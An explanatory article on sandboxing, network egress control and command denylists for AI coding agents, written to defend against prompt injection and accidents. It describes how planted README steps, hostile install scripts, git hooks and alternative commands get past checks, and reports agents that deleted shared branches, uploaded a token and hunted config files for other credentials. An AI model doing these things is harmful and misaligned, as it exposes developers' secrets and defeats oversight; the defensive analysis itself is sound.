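# Sandboxing and network egress control for AI coding agents, with DNS rebinding and other gaps between check and use

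## What a coding agent can do on a machine, and what has to be contained

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and write files, run commands and fetch web pages. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A developer might ask it in ordinary language to repair a broken login page. The agent searches the code, edits it, installs missing packages, runs the tests and reads the errors until it has a result to return. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what the agent's commands can access. Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox, and egress control means deciding which of that traffic to allow.

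Sandboxing and egress control are both much older than language models. Browsers run web pages in sandboxes, and companies have filtered outbound traffic for decades. Coding agents are a difficult case because they choose their commands as they go, often after reading text that a stranger wrote, and because their job legitimately includes downloading and running new code.

### From model output to running process

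The model only produces text, and a program around it, the harness, acts on the machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the working folder and the developer's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the developer, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to run a command in a particular folder with a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single request.

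In Bolin's example, the developer wants a diagram in the project's README, the text file that introduces a project to newcomers. The model asks for a command that prints the file, and the harness puts the contents into the next prompt. This is harmless here, but the same steps are enough for a stranger's words to reach the model without a break-in, because the agent opens the file as part of its work.

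Running a command starts a process, which is a program in execution with its own memory and an attached user account. A process can start child processes, which normally inherit the account, and one test command can start dozens of them. To do anything outside its own memory, such as opening a file or a network connection, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against the account's rights, regardless of whether a person or a model came up with the command.

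That account is normally the developer's own. The developer starts the harness from a terminal, so the harness and every process below it run with the developer's rights. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a guide from its AI Red Team, starts from this fact. An agent that needs one project folder can therefore also read the keys that log the developer in to other servers and the access tokens of unrelated projects. The harness can check a command before starting it but, as NVIDIA points out, it cannot observe what a child process does afterwards, so approving "run the tests" means approving whatever the tests contain. Operating-system sandboxes intervene at system calls, which is a better place because every descendant process has to make them too.

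### Hostile text, private data and a way out

Prompt injection is text in a file, page or tool result that the model takes as an instruction. Models are vulnerable to it because instructions and data reach them in the same stream of text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) notes that models have no reliable way to tell the two apart. NVIDIA lists several ways such text can reach an agent, including malicious repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project), a project's version history, replies from external tools, and the instruction files that many agents load when they start.

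An attacker can also get code to run without persuading the model to follow any instructions. If a test file in the repository or a package's installation script contains hostile code, the agent executes it when it runs the tests or installs the package.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A coding agent with a developer's full rights on a laptop meets all three. Removing any one prevents the theft, but a coding agent can hardly avoid unfamiliar text, and it needs at least the source code, which may itself be private. Much of the defence therefore depends on restricting outbound communication. Egress control does not stop a hijacked agent from deleting a folder or leaving a back door in the code, because neither requires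 sending data out.

The usual threat model assumes that the attacker controls some of what the agent reads or runs but has no other access, such as an account on the machine or a view of the session. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, a study of the lists of forbidden commands that developers give their agents, Chen and Lin (2026) assume a stronger attacker, who has read the restrictions, which projects often publish with their code, and can dictate the command that the agent proposes. These assumptions are sensible for designing limits, since the limits are meant for cases where an injection has already worked.

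Attacks of this kind do occur, but they appear rare in the counts made so far. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but agents still receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 4 more in the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories. Among the 43 attacks, 44% sought the agent's secrets, and more than half targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated checks. The count covers only hidden text, so it excludes attacks such as a README that openly lists a hostile command among its set-up steps.

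Recent models have also become harder to fool. In mid-2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three current Claude models in auto mode, where a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded in Codex's own reviewed mode and 19.03% in its Full Access mode. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, whereas a patient attacker could optimise them against the current one.

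### Accidents without an attacker

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and a model that pursues goals of its own. The company keeps an internal log of agents misbehaving. In one entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted Git branches from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to migrate a production database.

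None of these cases involved an attacker, and that affects which limits help. An agent that makes a mistake will mostly do so in an ordinary way, so a rule against the common form of a dangerous command probably catches a fair share of accidents, but an attacker looks for the form that the rule's author forgot. Accidents can still resemble attacks. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent met an authentication error and searched configuration files for other tokens, as a thief would. A sandbox also doesn't stop some accidents, such as deleting a branch on the shared server, because the agent has legitimate access to both the destination and the credential.

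An enforced limit blocks the actions it covers, whatever led the agent to attempt them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of the field, separates the model's decision from what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. It argues that a successful injection gains the attacker nothing if the system refuses the action. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example. Kao, Li and colleagues planted hostile instructions in README files and gave them to several agents. One, OpenDevin, found the private file, wrote a correct command to send it out and ran it. The transfer failed only because OpenDevin's sandbox blocked outbound traffic.

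### Why approval prompts wear out

The older safeguard is to ask the developer before each risky step, which Claude Code did by default for a long time. But people who approve prompts all day stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. Chen and Lin give the same figure, but they take it from Anthropic, so it is not a second measurement. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

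A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic published stronger evidence with the 97% figure. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a prepared environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also ran the study while making the case for replacing prompts with its classifier.

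Enforced limits let the harness ask for permission less often. The agent can run commands freely inside a boundary that the operating system enforces, and the harness needs to interrupt only when something tries to cross it. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Like the 93%, this figure comes from the product's vendor. It does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

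### Names, addresses and proxies

Computers on a network reach each other by IP address, a number written like 203.0.113.7 or, in the newer version of the protocol, as a longer string of hexadecimal digits. A port number identifies one service at that address; encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443. Programs usually start with a hostname, such as packages.example, and look up its address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The program sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds the answer and returns one or more IP addresses. The answer includes a time to live, which is how many seconds the recipient may reuse it before looking the name up again.

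The owner of a domain name chooses its addresses and their time to live, and can change both at any moment. Website operators routinely do this when they move to a new server. The network uses only the address to deliver a connection, so a filter that has approved a name has not approved any particular machine.

Some IP addresses work only locally. Loopback addresses, such as 127.0.0.1, lead back to the same machine, where a developer may well have a test database running without a password. Private addresses, such as those beginning with 10 or 192.168, belong to home and office networks. Link-local addresses, which begin with 169.254, work only on the part of the network the machine is directly connected to. All of these are internal addresses, which can be reached from the machine or its network but not from the public internet. An agent running on the machine can connect to them on behalf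 of an outsider who cannot.

The large cloud providers run a metadata service at the internal address 169.254.169.254, a small web server that gives a virtual machine its configuration. Depending on the settings, its replies can include temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account, so this address needs special care.

A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. If the only route out of a sandbox leads to a proxy outside it, the proxy receives every request to connect to a destination and can block it.

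### Time of check to time of use

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault occurs when something a program has checked is changed by something else before the program uses it. For example, someone sees enough money in their bank account for a bicycle in the morning, but the payment fails that evening because the rent went out at noon. When the check guards a security boundary and an attacker can make the change, the attacker gets past the check without having to defeat it.

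Checking the balance again just before paying would shorten the gap between check and payment but not eliminate it. A bank can eliminate the gap by checking the balance and reserving the money in a single operation, and most software fixes work the same way. DNS rebinding is the network version of this flaw: the owner of a hostname changes its address between the check and the connection.

Coding agents have had similar problems when opening a project. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts the folder, but Rashidi recounts that in versions before 1.0.111, code from an untrusted project could run before the user had accepted. A separate flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious repository extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust. Rashidi classes the first flaw with the TOCTOU races, although the code ran before the check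 was complete, whereas in the bicycle case the check was out of date by the time of the action. In both cases, nothing tied the action to the check.

### A failing test in an unfamiliar repository

Suppose a developer downloads an open-source library that nobody on the team has used before. One of its tests fails, and the developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The developer's laptop holds a login key for other servers and a cloud credential in an environment variable (a named setting that processes pass to the processes they start). It also runs a database on a loopback address.

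An attacker can plant an instruction in the README that a coding agent reads to learn how to build a project. Among the ordinary set-up steps, a paragraph tells the installer to collect some settings from the machine and send them to an outside server, supposedly to verify the installation. Kao and colleagues explain that this hides the instruction well because the agent is already following set-up instructions, so one more step looks like part of the task. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old, so the success rates are out of date. Their trial with human readers is less dated. Fifteen people each reviewed three such READMEs for clarity and completeness, and none identified the planted instruction, though nobody had told them to look for an attack.

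Next the agent installs packages, which requires a connection to a package registry and may run code included in the packages. Then it runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, come closest to measuring this sequence. In 20 real repositories, they planted code that sends a secret to a mock server, then gave agents ordinary tasks there. With Codex on GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, the secret reached the server in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to prepare the environment, and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Agents tended to treat test files as something to run and set-up files as something to inspect. Adding security rules to the prompt produced more warnings but did not reliably prevent the theft, often because the warning came after the code had run.

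The hostile material in that study was code in configuration and test files rather than prose in a README, and the agents had permission to do everything, so the percentages describe an agent without containment. The developer's request here is nominally a bug fix, the safest of the tasks, but the agent has to install packages and run the tests at least once to complete it. It has to read and write the project folder, reach a package registry and execute code that nobody on the team has reviewed. It doesn't need the login key, the cloud credential, the database or the server that the README names.

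## How operating-system sandboxes confine files and processes

An operating-system sandbox can limit the agent to what its task needs, through rules that the kernel applies to every command the agent runs. Linux and macOS each offer several mechanisms for this, which differ in the information their rules can use. Landlock rules, for example, can treat two files differently but not two network addresses. Most working sandboxes therefore combine several mechanisms.

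### Namespaces and bubblewrap

Processes on a Linux machine normally share one tree of files, one list of running processes and one set of network devices. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of one of these. A process in its own mount namespace, for example, has a separate file tree, and if the developer's keys are missing from that tree, the process cannot open them. Containers such as Docker's combine namespaces with a packaged file tree called an image.

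Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that creates namespaces and starts a command inside them. According to its README, the sandbox begins with an empty file tree in memory, which disappears when the last process in the sandbox exits. The calling program then adds folders from the real machine, each read-only or writable. It can also give the sandbox a separate process list, which hides every program outside the sandbox, and a separate network with only a loopback device. Inside that network, 127.0.0.1 refers to the sandbox itself, so the command can't reach a database on the developer's own loopback address.

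Bubblewrap also sets a kernel flag called no_new_privs. Some Linux programs, such as the one that changes a user's password, run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. The flag prevents programs started inside the sandbox from gaining rights this way, which blocks a traditional method of escape.

Namespaces offer only coarse control. A network namespace can remove a process's network access, but it cannot allow access to just one website. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, his documentation for a different kernel mechanism, notes that namespaces were not designed for access control and that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted processes can manipulate them. Bubblewrap supplies no policy of its own, and its maintainers stress that protection depends entirely on the arguments the calling program passes. A harness that adds the whole home folder as writable therefore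 gets very little protection.

Creating most kinds of namespace requires administrator rights. Bubblewrap avoids this by using a user namespace, in which an ordinary user holds those rights over the namespace only. Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* lists the user namespace as a requirement unless root, the administrator account, runs the program. Some distributions restrict user namespaces because they expose more kernel code to ordinary users, and that code has had serious bugs. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, an administrator may have to add an exception before bubblewrap works, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. On some systems where user namespaces are unavailable, bubblewrap itself has historically been installed with root rights, according to Debian's notes on the package.

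### Landlock

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets a process give up rights without an administrator's help. The process first lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading files, writing files or connecting over TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. It then adds rules that permit some of these actions in particular cases, such as reading and executing anything under /usr, where Linux keeps most of its programs. Once the process applies this ruleset to itself, the kernel refuses every listed action that no rule permits. The process cannot remove the ruleset, but it can add more, up to a total of sixteen. A file access has to satisfy all of them as well as the ordinary file permissions.

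A file rule covers a folder and everything beneath it. Landlock refuses any move or link that would give a program more access to a file, so a program can't get around a rule by moving a read-only file into a writable folder.

The network rules are much cruder, because they specify a port but not an address. A process allowed to connect to port 443 can connect to that port on any machine, so a coding agent's sandbox needs another mechanism to restrict destinations. The TCP rules also arrived late, in Linux 6.7, according to Linux man-pages' *landlock(7)*. In June 2026, Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*, submitted the equivalent rules for UDP, the protocol that carries most DNS lookups. On a kernel without the UDP rules, a Landlock ruleset that blocks every TCP port still leaves UDP open.

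Since Linux 6.12, Landlock can also stop a process from sending signals to programs outside the sandbox, for example to shut them down. It can also block connections to some Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Newer versions cover the sockets that appear as files, and can limit which namespaces and administrator privileges a process may use.

No Landlock rule yet covers looking up a file's size and dates, or changing its permissions and owner, so the process keeps whatever rights its account has to do these things. Files that it opened before applying the ruleset also stay open. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever protection their kernel supports, since users are better off with some of it than with none. But this means the same harness can have a weaker sandbox on a machine with an older kernel without reporting an error.

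### Seccomp filters

Linux offers several hundred system calls, many of which a typical program never uses. Each one gives programs access to kernel code that may contain a bug. A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs whenever a process makes a system call. It receives the call's number, which identifies the operation, and the call's arguments. Its result determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error, ends the process or passes the decision to another process.

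A system call argument can be a plain value or a pointer, which is the memory address where the kernel will find the actual data. A filter can compare plain values but cannot follow pointers. File names are passed by pointer, so the filter can recognise an attempt to open a file but cannot tell a test file from a private key. The IP address in a request to connect is also passed by pointer, so the filter cannot check it either. The type of socket is a plain value, which a filter can check, and Anthropic offers an optional filter that blocks Unix domain sockets.

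Seccomp filters cannot read the data behind a pointer, which prevents a TOCTOU fault in which another thread of the process changes the data after the filter has read it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build one. Filtering reduces how much of the kernel hostile code can reach.

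### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS includes its own mechanism, Seatbelt. The harness supplies a profile, a set of rules about which files a process may read or write and which network connections it may make, and the kernel applies the profile to the process and its children. Unlike bubblewrap, Seatbelt does not build a separate file tree. A forbidden file stays in its usual place and the kernel refuses the attempt to open it.

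Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Several command-line programs written in Go may fail to verify encrypted connections under Seatbelt, and one of Anthropic's suggested remedies is to run them outside the sandbox.

### gVisor and microVMs

Namespaces, Landlock, seccomp filters and Seatbelt all leave the agent's commands running on the same kernel as everything else on the machine. Hostile code that triggers a serious bug in that kernel may be able to bypass the sandbox's rules, because the kernel enforces them.

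gVisor is designed as an additional defence against such bugs, according to its *Security Model*. It is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Its largest component, the Sentry, provides the system calls, memory management and other kernel functions that an application needs, according to gVisor's introduction. When a command opens a file, its system call goes to the Sentry instead of the host's kernel. The Sentry handles the call in its own code, written in a language that prevents many memory errors, and makes only a limited set of calls to the host, according to gVisor's developers. To exploit the host's kernel, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a bug that those few calls can reach.

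A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the usual parts left out so that it starts quickly. Firecracker is a well-known program for running microVMs. Each microVM boots its own kernel, which is how Edera, a company that sells this kind of isolation, distinguishes it from an ordinary container. Hostile code that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

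### How child processes inherit the limits

An installation command starts a package manager, which may start a package's install script, which may start a compiler. Each new process inherits its parent's Landlock rules and seccomp filters and starts in the same namespaces. A third-party install script therefore runs under the same restrictions as the command the agent chose, even if nobody knew the package contained a script. The harness has to apply Landlock rules before the command starts, because by default they cover only the thread that adopts them and any threads or processes it later creates. The newest kernels can extend the rules to every thread in a running process.

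Processes started by the agent's command inherit the sandbox's restrictions, but programs already running outside the sandbox do not. If the command can send requests to one of those programs, the program carries them out with its own rights. For example, the docker command normally passes requests through a Unix domain socket to a background service, which starts the containers. Anthropic warns that a sandbox which allows this socket effectively grants access to the host. Bubblewrap's maintainers make the same point about D-Bus, the message system of Linux desktops. A sandbox therefore has to control local sockets as well as files and the network.

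### One command under a typical policy

Suppose the agent installs the unfamiliar library's packages on Linux under Claude Code's default policy, which is a common one. Commands can read most of the machine but write only in the project folder, and they have no direct network access.

The harness first starts bubblewrap with arguments that mount the machine's files as read-only and the project folder as writable in a new file tree, and give the package manager an empty network. The harness also adds a socket that leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. Bubblewrap then creates the namespaces, sets no_new_privs and starts the package manager.

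The package manager can read its own program files and the project's list of dependencies. It downloads the packages through the proxy, if the proxy permits the registry, and writes them into the project. If it also tries to save copies to a cache folder in the home folder, that write fails. The developer can then allow writes to that cache folder, which Anthropic recommends over running the package manager outside the sandbox.

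Suppose one of the packages contains a hostile install script. The script tries to add a line to the shell's start-up file, which runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, but the file is read-only. It tries to reach the developer's database on 127.0.0.1 but reaches only the sandbox's own empty loopback device. It has no network, so it cannot connect directly to the attacker's server and would have to get its request past the proxy.

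The script can still read the developer's login key. The policy permits reading almost everywhere, and Anthropic warns that its default includes the usual locations of SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials. With this default, only the network restriction protects the key. A developer can block reading of those folders by name, or block the whole home folder and allow only the project. The second option better protects secrets stored in unexpected places but will probably break tools that keep their settings in the home folder.

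The network restriction in turn depends on the file rules. Anthropic notes that an agent without file limits could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access, for example by tampering with a program that runs outside it. Neither kind of rule covers the cloud credential in the environment variable, which the package manager and the script inherit unless the harness removes it.

### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

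An agent may run dozens of commands a minute, so sandbox startup time adds up. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) describes a Linux sandbox designed for this use that needs neither root privileges nor a container image.

Sandlock divides its rules by whether they can be decided before the command starts. Landlock rules and a seccomp filter can specify the folders a command may write to, the TCP ports it may use and the system calls it may never make, and the kernel enforces these limits by itself. Other decisions depend on what the command does while it runs, such as which host it contacts, which program it starts next or which page it requests from a website. For these, the seccomp filter pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox, which allows the call, refuses it or performs it on the command's behalf.

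Salaün is sceptical of supervisors because a process that enforces limits from outside the kernel can suffer race conditions or misjudge the kernel's state. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock leaves only a small share of the decisions to its supervisor. The supervisor acts on its own copy of a connection request, and Sandlock pins each permitted hostname to the address it had when the sandbox started. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation. It also refuses to start on a kernel whose version of Landlock is too old, whereas Salaün's approach would run with fewer protections.

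The supervisor makes some useful policies possible. The harness can withdraw network access when the tests start, so that the installation can reach the registry but the tests cannot reach anything. Sandlock can hold file changes in a separate layer until the developer accepts or discards them. It can also give each command in a chain different rights, so that a command with private data has no network access and a command with network access receives only what the earlier one passes along. This separates Willison's three conditions for data theft. Wang and Zheng acknowledge, though, that Sandlock does not check the data passed between commands and that the developer has to find a division that works.

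Ten cases tested Sandlock's restrictions. Sandlock refused a read and a write outside the permitted folders and allowed both inside them. It refused a connection to a host that was not on the allowlist and allowed one to a host that was. In a chain of commands, the command with access to a private folder could read it, but the neighbouring command could not. The last two cases exceeded limits on the number of processes and on memory, and Sandlock stopped both. These results show that the rules work when a program directly attempts a forbidden action, but they do not measure resistance to an attacker who looks for a way around the rules.

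Wang and Zheng measured speed on one workstation with a six-core processor. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, of which the sandbox added about 5, and about 44 times as long in Docker. Docker ran with root rights, which Wang and Zheng say is the more favourable set-up for it. The ratio applies to a harness that starts a new container for every command. A harness that keeps one container open for the whole session incurs most of the delay only once.

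The supervisor added about 35 microseconds to the round trip when two sandboxed programs exchanged a short message and a reply, which is negligible compared with the time a web request takes. Python, Node, make and the testing tool pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng developed Sandlock themselves and call their evaluation preliminary.

### The mechanisms compared

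The table also includes Wang and Zheng's approximate startup times for other tools. They describe measurements only for Sandlock and for Docker with root rights, so the other figures are best taken as rough guides.

| Mechanism | Strength | Startup | Privileges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | Weak alone: blocks kinds of system call but cannot tell files or addresses apart | Part of Sandlock's 5 ms | None, once no_new_privs is set |
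| Landlock | Moderate: controls folders, ports and some local channels on the host's kernel | Part of Sandlock's 5 ms | None, if the kernel has it enabled |
| Bubblewrap | Moderate: hides files, processes and the network on the host's kernel | About 30 ms | None where the system permits user namespaces |
| Seatbelt | Moderate: controls files and network connections on the host's kernel | No figure | None; part of macOS |
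| Sandlock | Moderate: adds rules for hosts and web requests, on the host's kernel | About 6 ms | None; Linux 6.12 or later |
| Docker without root | Moderate: packages namespaces and a seccomp filter, on the host's kernel | About 300 ms | User namespaces and some configuration |
| gVisor | Strong: puts a second kernel in front of the host's | About 200 ms | No hardware virtualisation required |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Strongest: has its own kernel behind a virtual machine's boundary | About 100 ms | Access to hardware virtualisation |

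If these figures are even roughly right, stronger isolation does not always mean slower startup, since the microVM starts faster than the container. But stronger isolation has other drawbacks. MicroVMs need an image, and Wang and Zheng note that gVisor can slow down build tools or fail to run them properly.

### Shared kernels, shared folders and files that run later

Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from their threat model and recommend a microVM for machines that mutually hostile users share. NVIDIA also recommends a separate kernel for coding agents where possible. How much a separate kernel helps a developer depends on the likely attacker. An attacker can use a planted README to steal a login key without a kernel bug if the agent can read the key and send it over the network, so file and network rules are probably the first priority for most developers.

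A separate kernel also doesn't protect folders that the developer shares with the sandbox. An agent in a microVM still needs access to the project, but if the developer shares the whole home folder for convenience, the agent can also read or change keys, shell start-up files and every other project without breaking the virtual machine's boundary. Bubblewrap's maintainers warn that anything mounted into a sandbox could help hostile code gain further rights. Write access is more dangerous than read access. Anthropic singles out shell configuration files and folders containing programs the developer runs, because changes there take effect outside the sandbox.

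The project folder is harder to protect because the agent has to write there, and programs outside the sandbox run code and commands from files in that folder. Git can run hooks, which are scripts in the project's Git folder, when the developer makes a commit. An editor may have project settings that start commands, and coding agents load their own hooks and tool settings. The sandbox's rules allow an install script to write to these files, and the harm comes later, when a program the developer trusts runs them with the developer's full rights. Researchers found weaknesses of these kinds in several products in 2026.

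The usual defence keeps such configuration files read-only even where the rest of the folder is writable. NVIDIA regards this as mandatory for an agent's own configuration files, wherever they are, and would not let the developer approve an exception, so a person has to make any change by hand. Anthropic's sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's settings files so that a command cannot loosen its own policy. When the agent works in a linked worktree, an additional working copy of a Git repository, it can write to the main repository's Git folder to make commits but cannot change the hooks or configuration there.

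A list of protected files is a denylist, so its author has to anticipate every file that the developer's tools might run, including tools installed later. Some files cannot go on the list because the agent has to edit them. An agent asked to fix a test may need to change the test files, the build script or the dependency list, and if the developer then runs the tests outside the sandbox, any code the agent added to those files runs outside it too. The developer can read the changes first or run the tests in a sandbox as well. NVIDIA goes further and recommends sandboxing the whole editor, including its hooks and the helper programs it starts.

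## Command rules and argument arrays

A sandbox limits which files and servers a command can reach, regardless of the command's purpose, so most harnesses also check each command against written rules before running it. UT Austin teaches the two controls as the questions of what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Claude Code's permission rules help determine both, and a sandbox adds operating-system limits on what the agent can touch.

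### The three-list gate

The rules usually form three lists. A denylist names commands that the harness refuses, and an allowlist names commands that it runs without asking. All other commands fall on what Chen and Lin call the ask-list, and the developer or, in some products, a second model decides whether to run them. They describe this arrangement in Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode.

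*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gives a small example of command rules. Its harness refuses commands such as `sudo`, `git push` and forced recursive deletion. It runs thirteen commands that normally only read, such as `ls` and `git status`, without the developer's approval. The developer decides whether to allow any other command.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Suppose the agent proposes `git status && npm test`, which shows the state of the project and then runs its tests. Claude Code splits the line into two commands, and no deny or ask rule matches either. `git status` is on a built-in list of read-only commands, but no rule allows `npm test`, so the developer sees a prompt. If the developer chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an allow rule for `npm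 test`.

A narrower rule does not take precedence over a broader one. If a deny rule covers every use of `aws`, the program that controls Amazon's cloud services, an allow rule for one harmless `aws` command has no effect. Codex gets much the same result by finding every matching rule and applying the most restrictive, as OpenAI's *Rules* explains.

Refusals have to come first because people and programs other than the developer can often add permissions. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn mainly from building one desktop harness, Joshi (2026) requires that no later step turn a refusal into an approval, and that a project's own allow rules take effect only after the developer trusts the folder. Without the trust requirement, a stranger's repository could bring its own permissions with it.

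Products meet these requirements only in part. Codex loads a project's rules only once the developer trusts the project. In Claude Code, a hook can refuse a call, but a hook that approves one does not bypass the deny and ask rules. However, a mod, a kind of extension that users install, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, unless an organisation manages the settings or the user logs in with a Team or Enterprise account. Joshi's own harness failed the test of whether refusals come before everything else.

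### What a rule can and cannot test

Chen and Lin define a deny rule as a yes-or-no test on a program and its arguments. A rule $r$ blocks program $c$ with the argument list $a$ if $r(c, a)$ is true. A denylist $L$ with $n$ rules blocks the command if any one of them does:

$$\text{blocked}_L(c, a) = r_1(c, a) \lor r_2(c, a) \lor \dots \lor r_n(c, a)$$

The rule might compare the first few words or use wildcards, but either way it matches only the text of the command. Chen and Lin define the effect of a command separately, as the change it makes to the state of the machine. That change depends on things outside the text. For example, the line `npm test` stays the same when someone edits the project's test script, so an allow rule that the developer saved on Monday also covers whatever the script does on Friday.

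Different commands can also have the same effect. One denylist that Chen and Lin found on GitHub has six rules, each of which stops a common program from printing files with `.env` in their names. These files often hold passwords. But other ordinary programs can print the same files using only their documented features.

The opposite problem occurs when one program has many uses. A command that prints the README can also print a private key, and a rule that matches only the program's name can't distinguish the two uses. A rule that matches the arguments can, but only if its author anticipates every way of writing the path. Anthropic's documentation warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

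### Reading a command as the shell does

The gate also has to identify every program a line will start. Agents usually write commands for a shell, the program that interprets what people type in a terminal. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* passes the model's text to a shell so that features such as pipes and redirects work. A pipe sends one program's output to another, and a redirect sends it to a file. A single line can therefore contain several commands.

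*Sema Code* (2026) describes an engine for building coding agents into other software. The engine allows a compound command only if the program at the start of every part is on the allowlist, so putting a harmless command first does not get a disallowed one approved. On its own, this rule checks only the programs' names, not their arguments.

Claude Code runs a compound command without asking only if every part is permitted, but a deny rule takes effect if any part matches, even one nested inside a loop. It also applies its rules to the command inside some wrappers, which are programs that run another command under conditions such as a time limit. If it cannot fully parse a line, it does not treat the line as read-only and asks for approval. It always asks for approval if a line is longer than 10,000 characters.

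Codex splits a line only if it is a plain chain of commands, with no variables, wildcards, redirects or loops. It treats anything more complicated as one call to the shell, with the whole script as an argument. A rule that allows one of the programs inside the script then doesn't match, which is safe. But a rule that forbids one of them doesn't match either, which leaves the decision to Codex's approval settings and its sandbox.

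Joshi argues that a harness should approve a command only if it can determine exactly what the shell will do with it, but that a rough parse is enough for refusal, which should catch anything that might be dangerous. In one harness Joshi describes, the parser could find a command's name but split some lines into words differently from the shell. The harness relied on this parser to approve commands, so it could approve a line that it parsed as harmless but that the shell would run as a different command.

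Joshi proposes reading commands strictly when approving them and permissively when refusing them, with a prompt for anything the strict reading does not cover. To test this, a developer takes each permitted form, inserts every kind of space and control character between its words, and confirms that none of the variants runs without a prompt. Joshi's own harness does not yet meet this standard. That is one builder's assessment of one product, but it suggests that the standard is hard to meet even for the person who wrote it.

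### ShellSieve's test of 1,709 denylists

An incomplete denylist can let a harmful command through even when the command is parsed perfectly. Chen and Lin studied how often denylists are incomplete. Authors rarely record what a denylist is for, so Chen and Lin inferred it from the rules. If a list blocks at least one command that deletes files, they assume its author wants to prevent deletion. The list fully blocks deletion only if it blocks every command on the machine that can delete a file.

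Chen and Lin limited the study to seven file operations: printing contents, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group. Their tool, ShellSieve, first gives a language model a program's documentation. The model proposes which of the seven operations the program can perform on its own, and with which arguments. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this step and applied it to both the commands in the denylists and the programs on a standard Debian Linux system.

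ShellSieve then runs each proposed command in a bubblewrap sandbox and checks its effect. To test whether a command prints a file, it puts a marker in the file and looks for the marker in the output. To test deletion, it checks whether the file is gone. If the command fails, the model receives the error message and may revise the command, up to five times. Finally, ShellSieve counts a command as a gap if it performs an operation that the denylist targets and no rule blocks it. The reported gaps are real because each command had the effect when it ran, but the model may have missed others, so the number reported is a minimum.

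The 1,709 denylists (1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex) came from public GitHub projects and contained 13,332 rules, about eight per list. For each of the seven operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that targeted it left at least one gap. Lists from projects with at least 1,000 stars did better on four of the operations, but there were only eleven such lists. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an attacker who had read a project's denylist could afford the same search.

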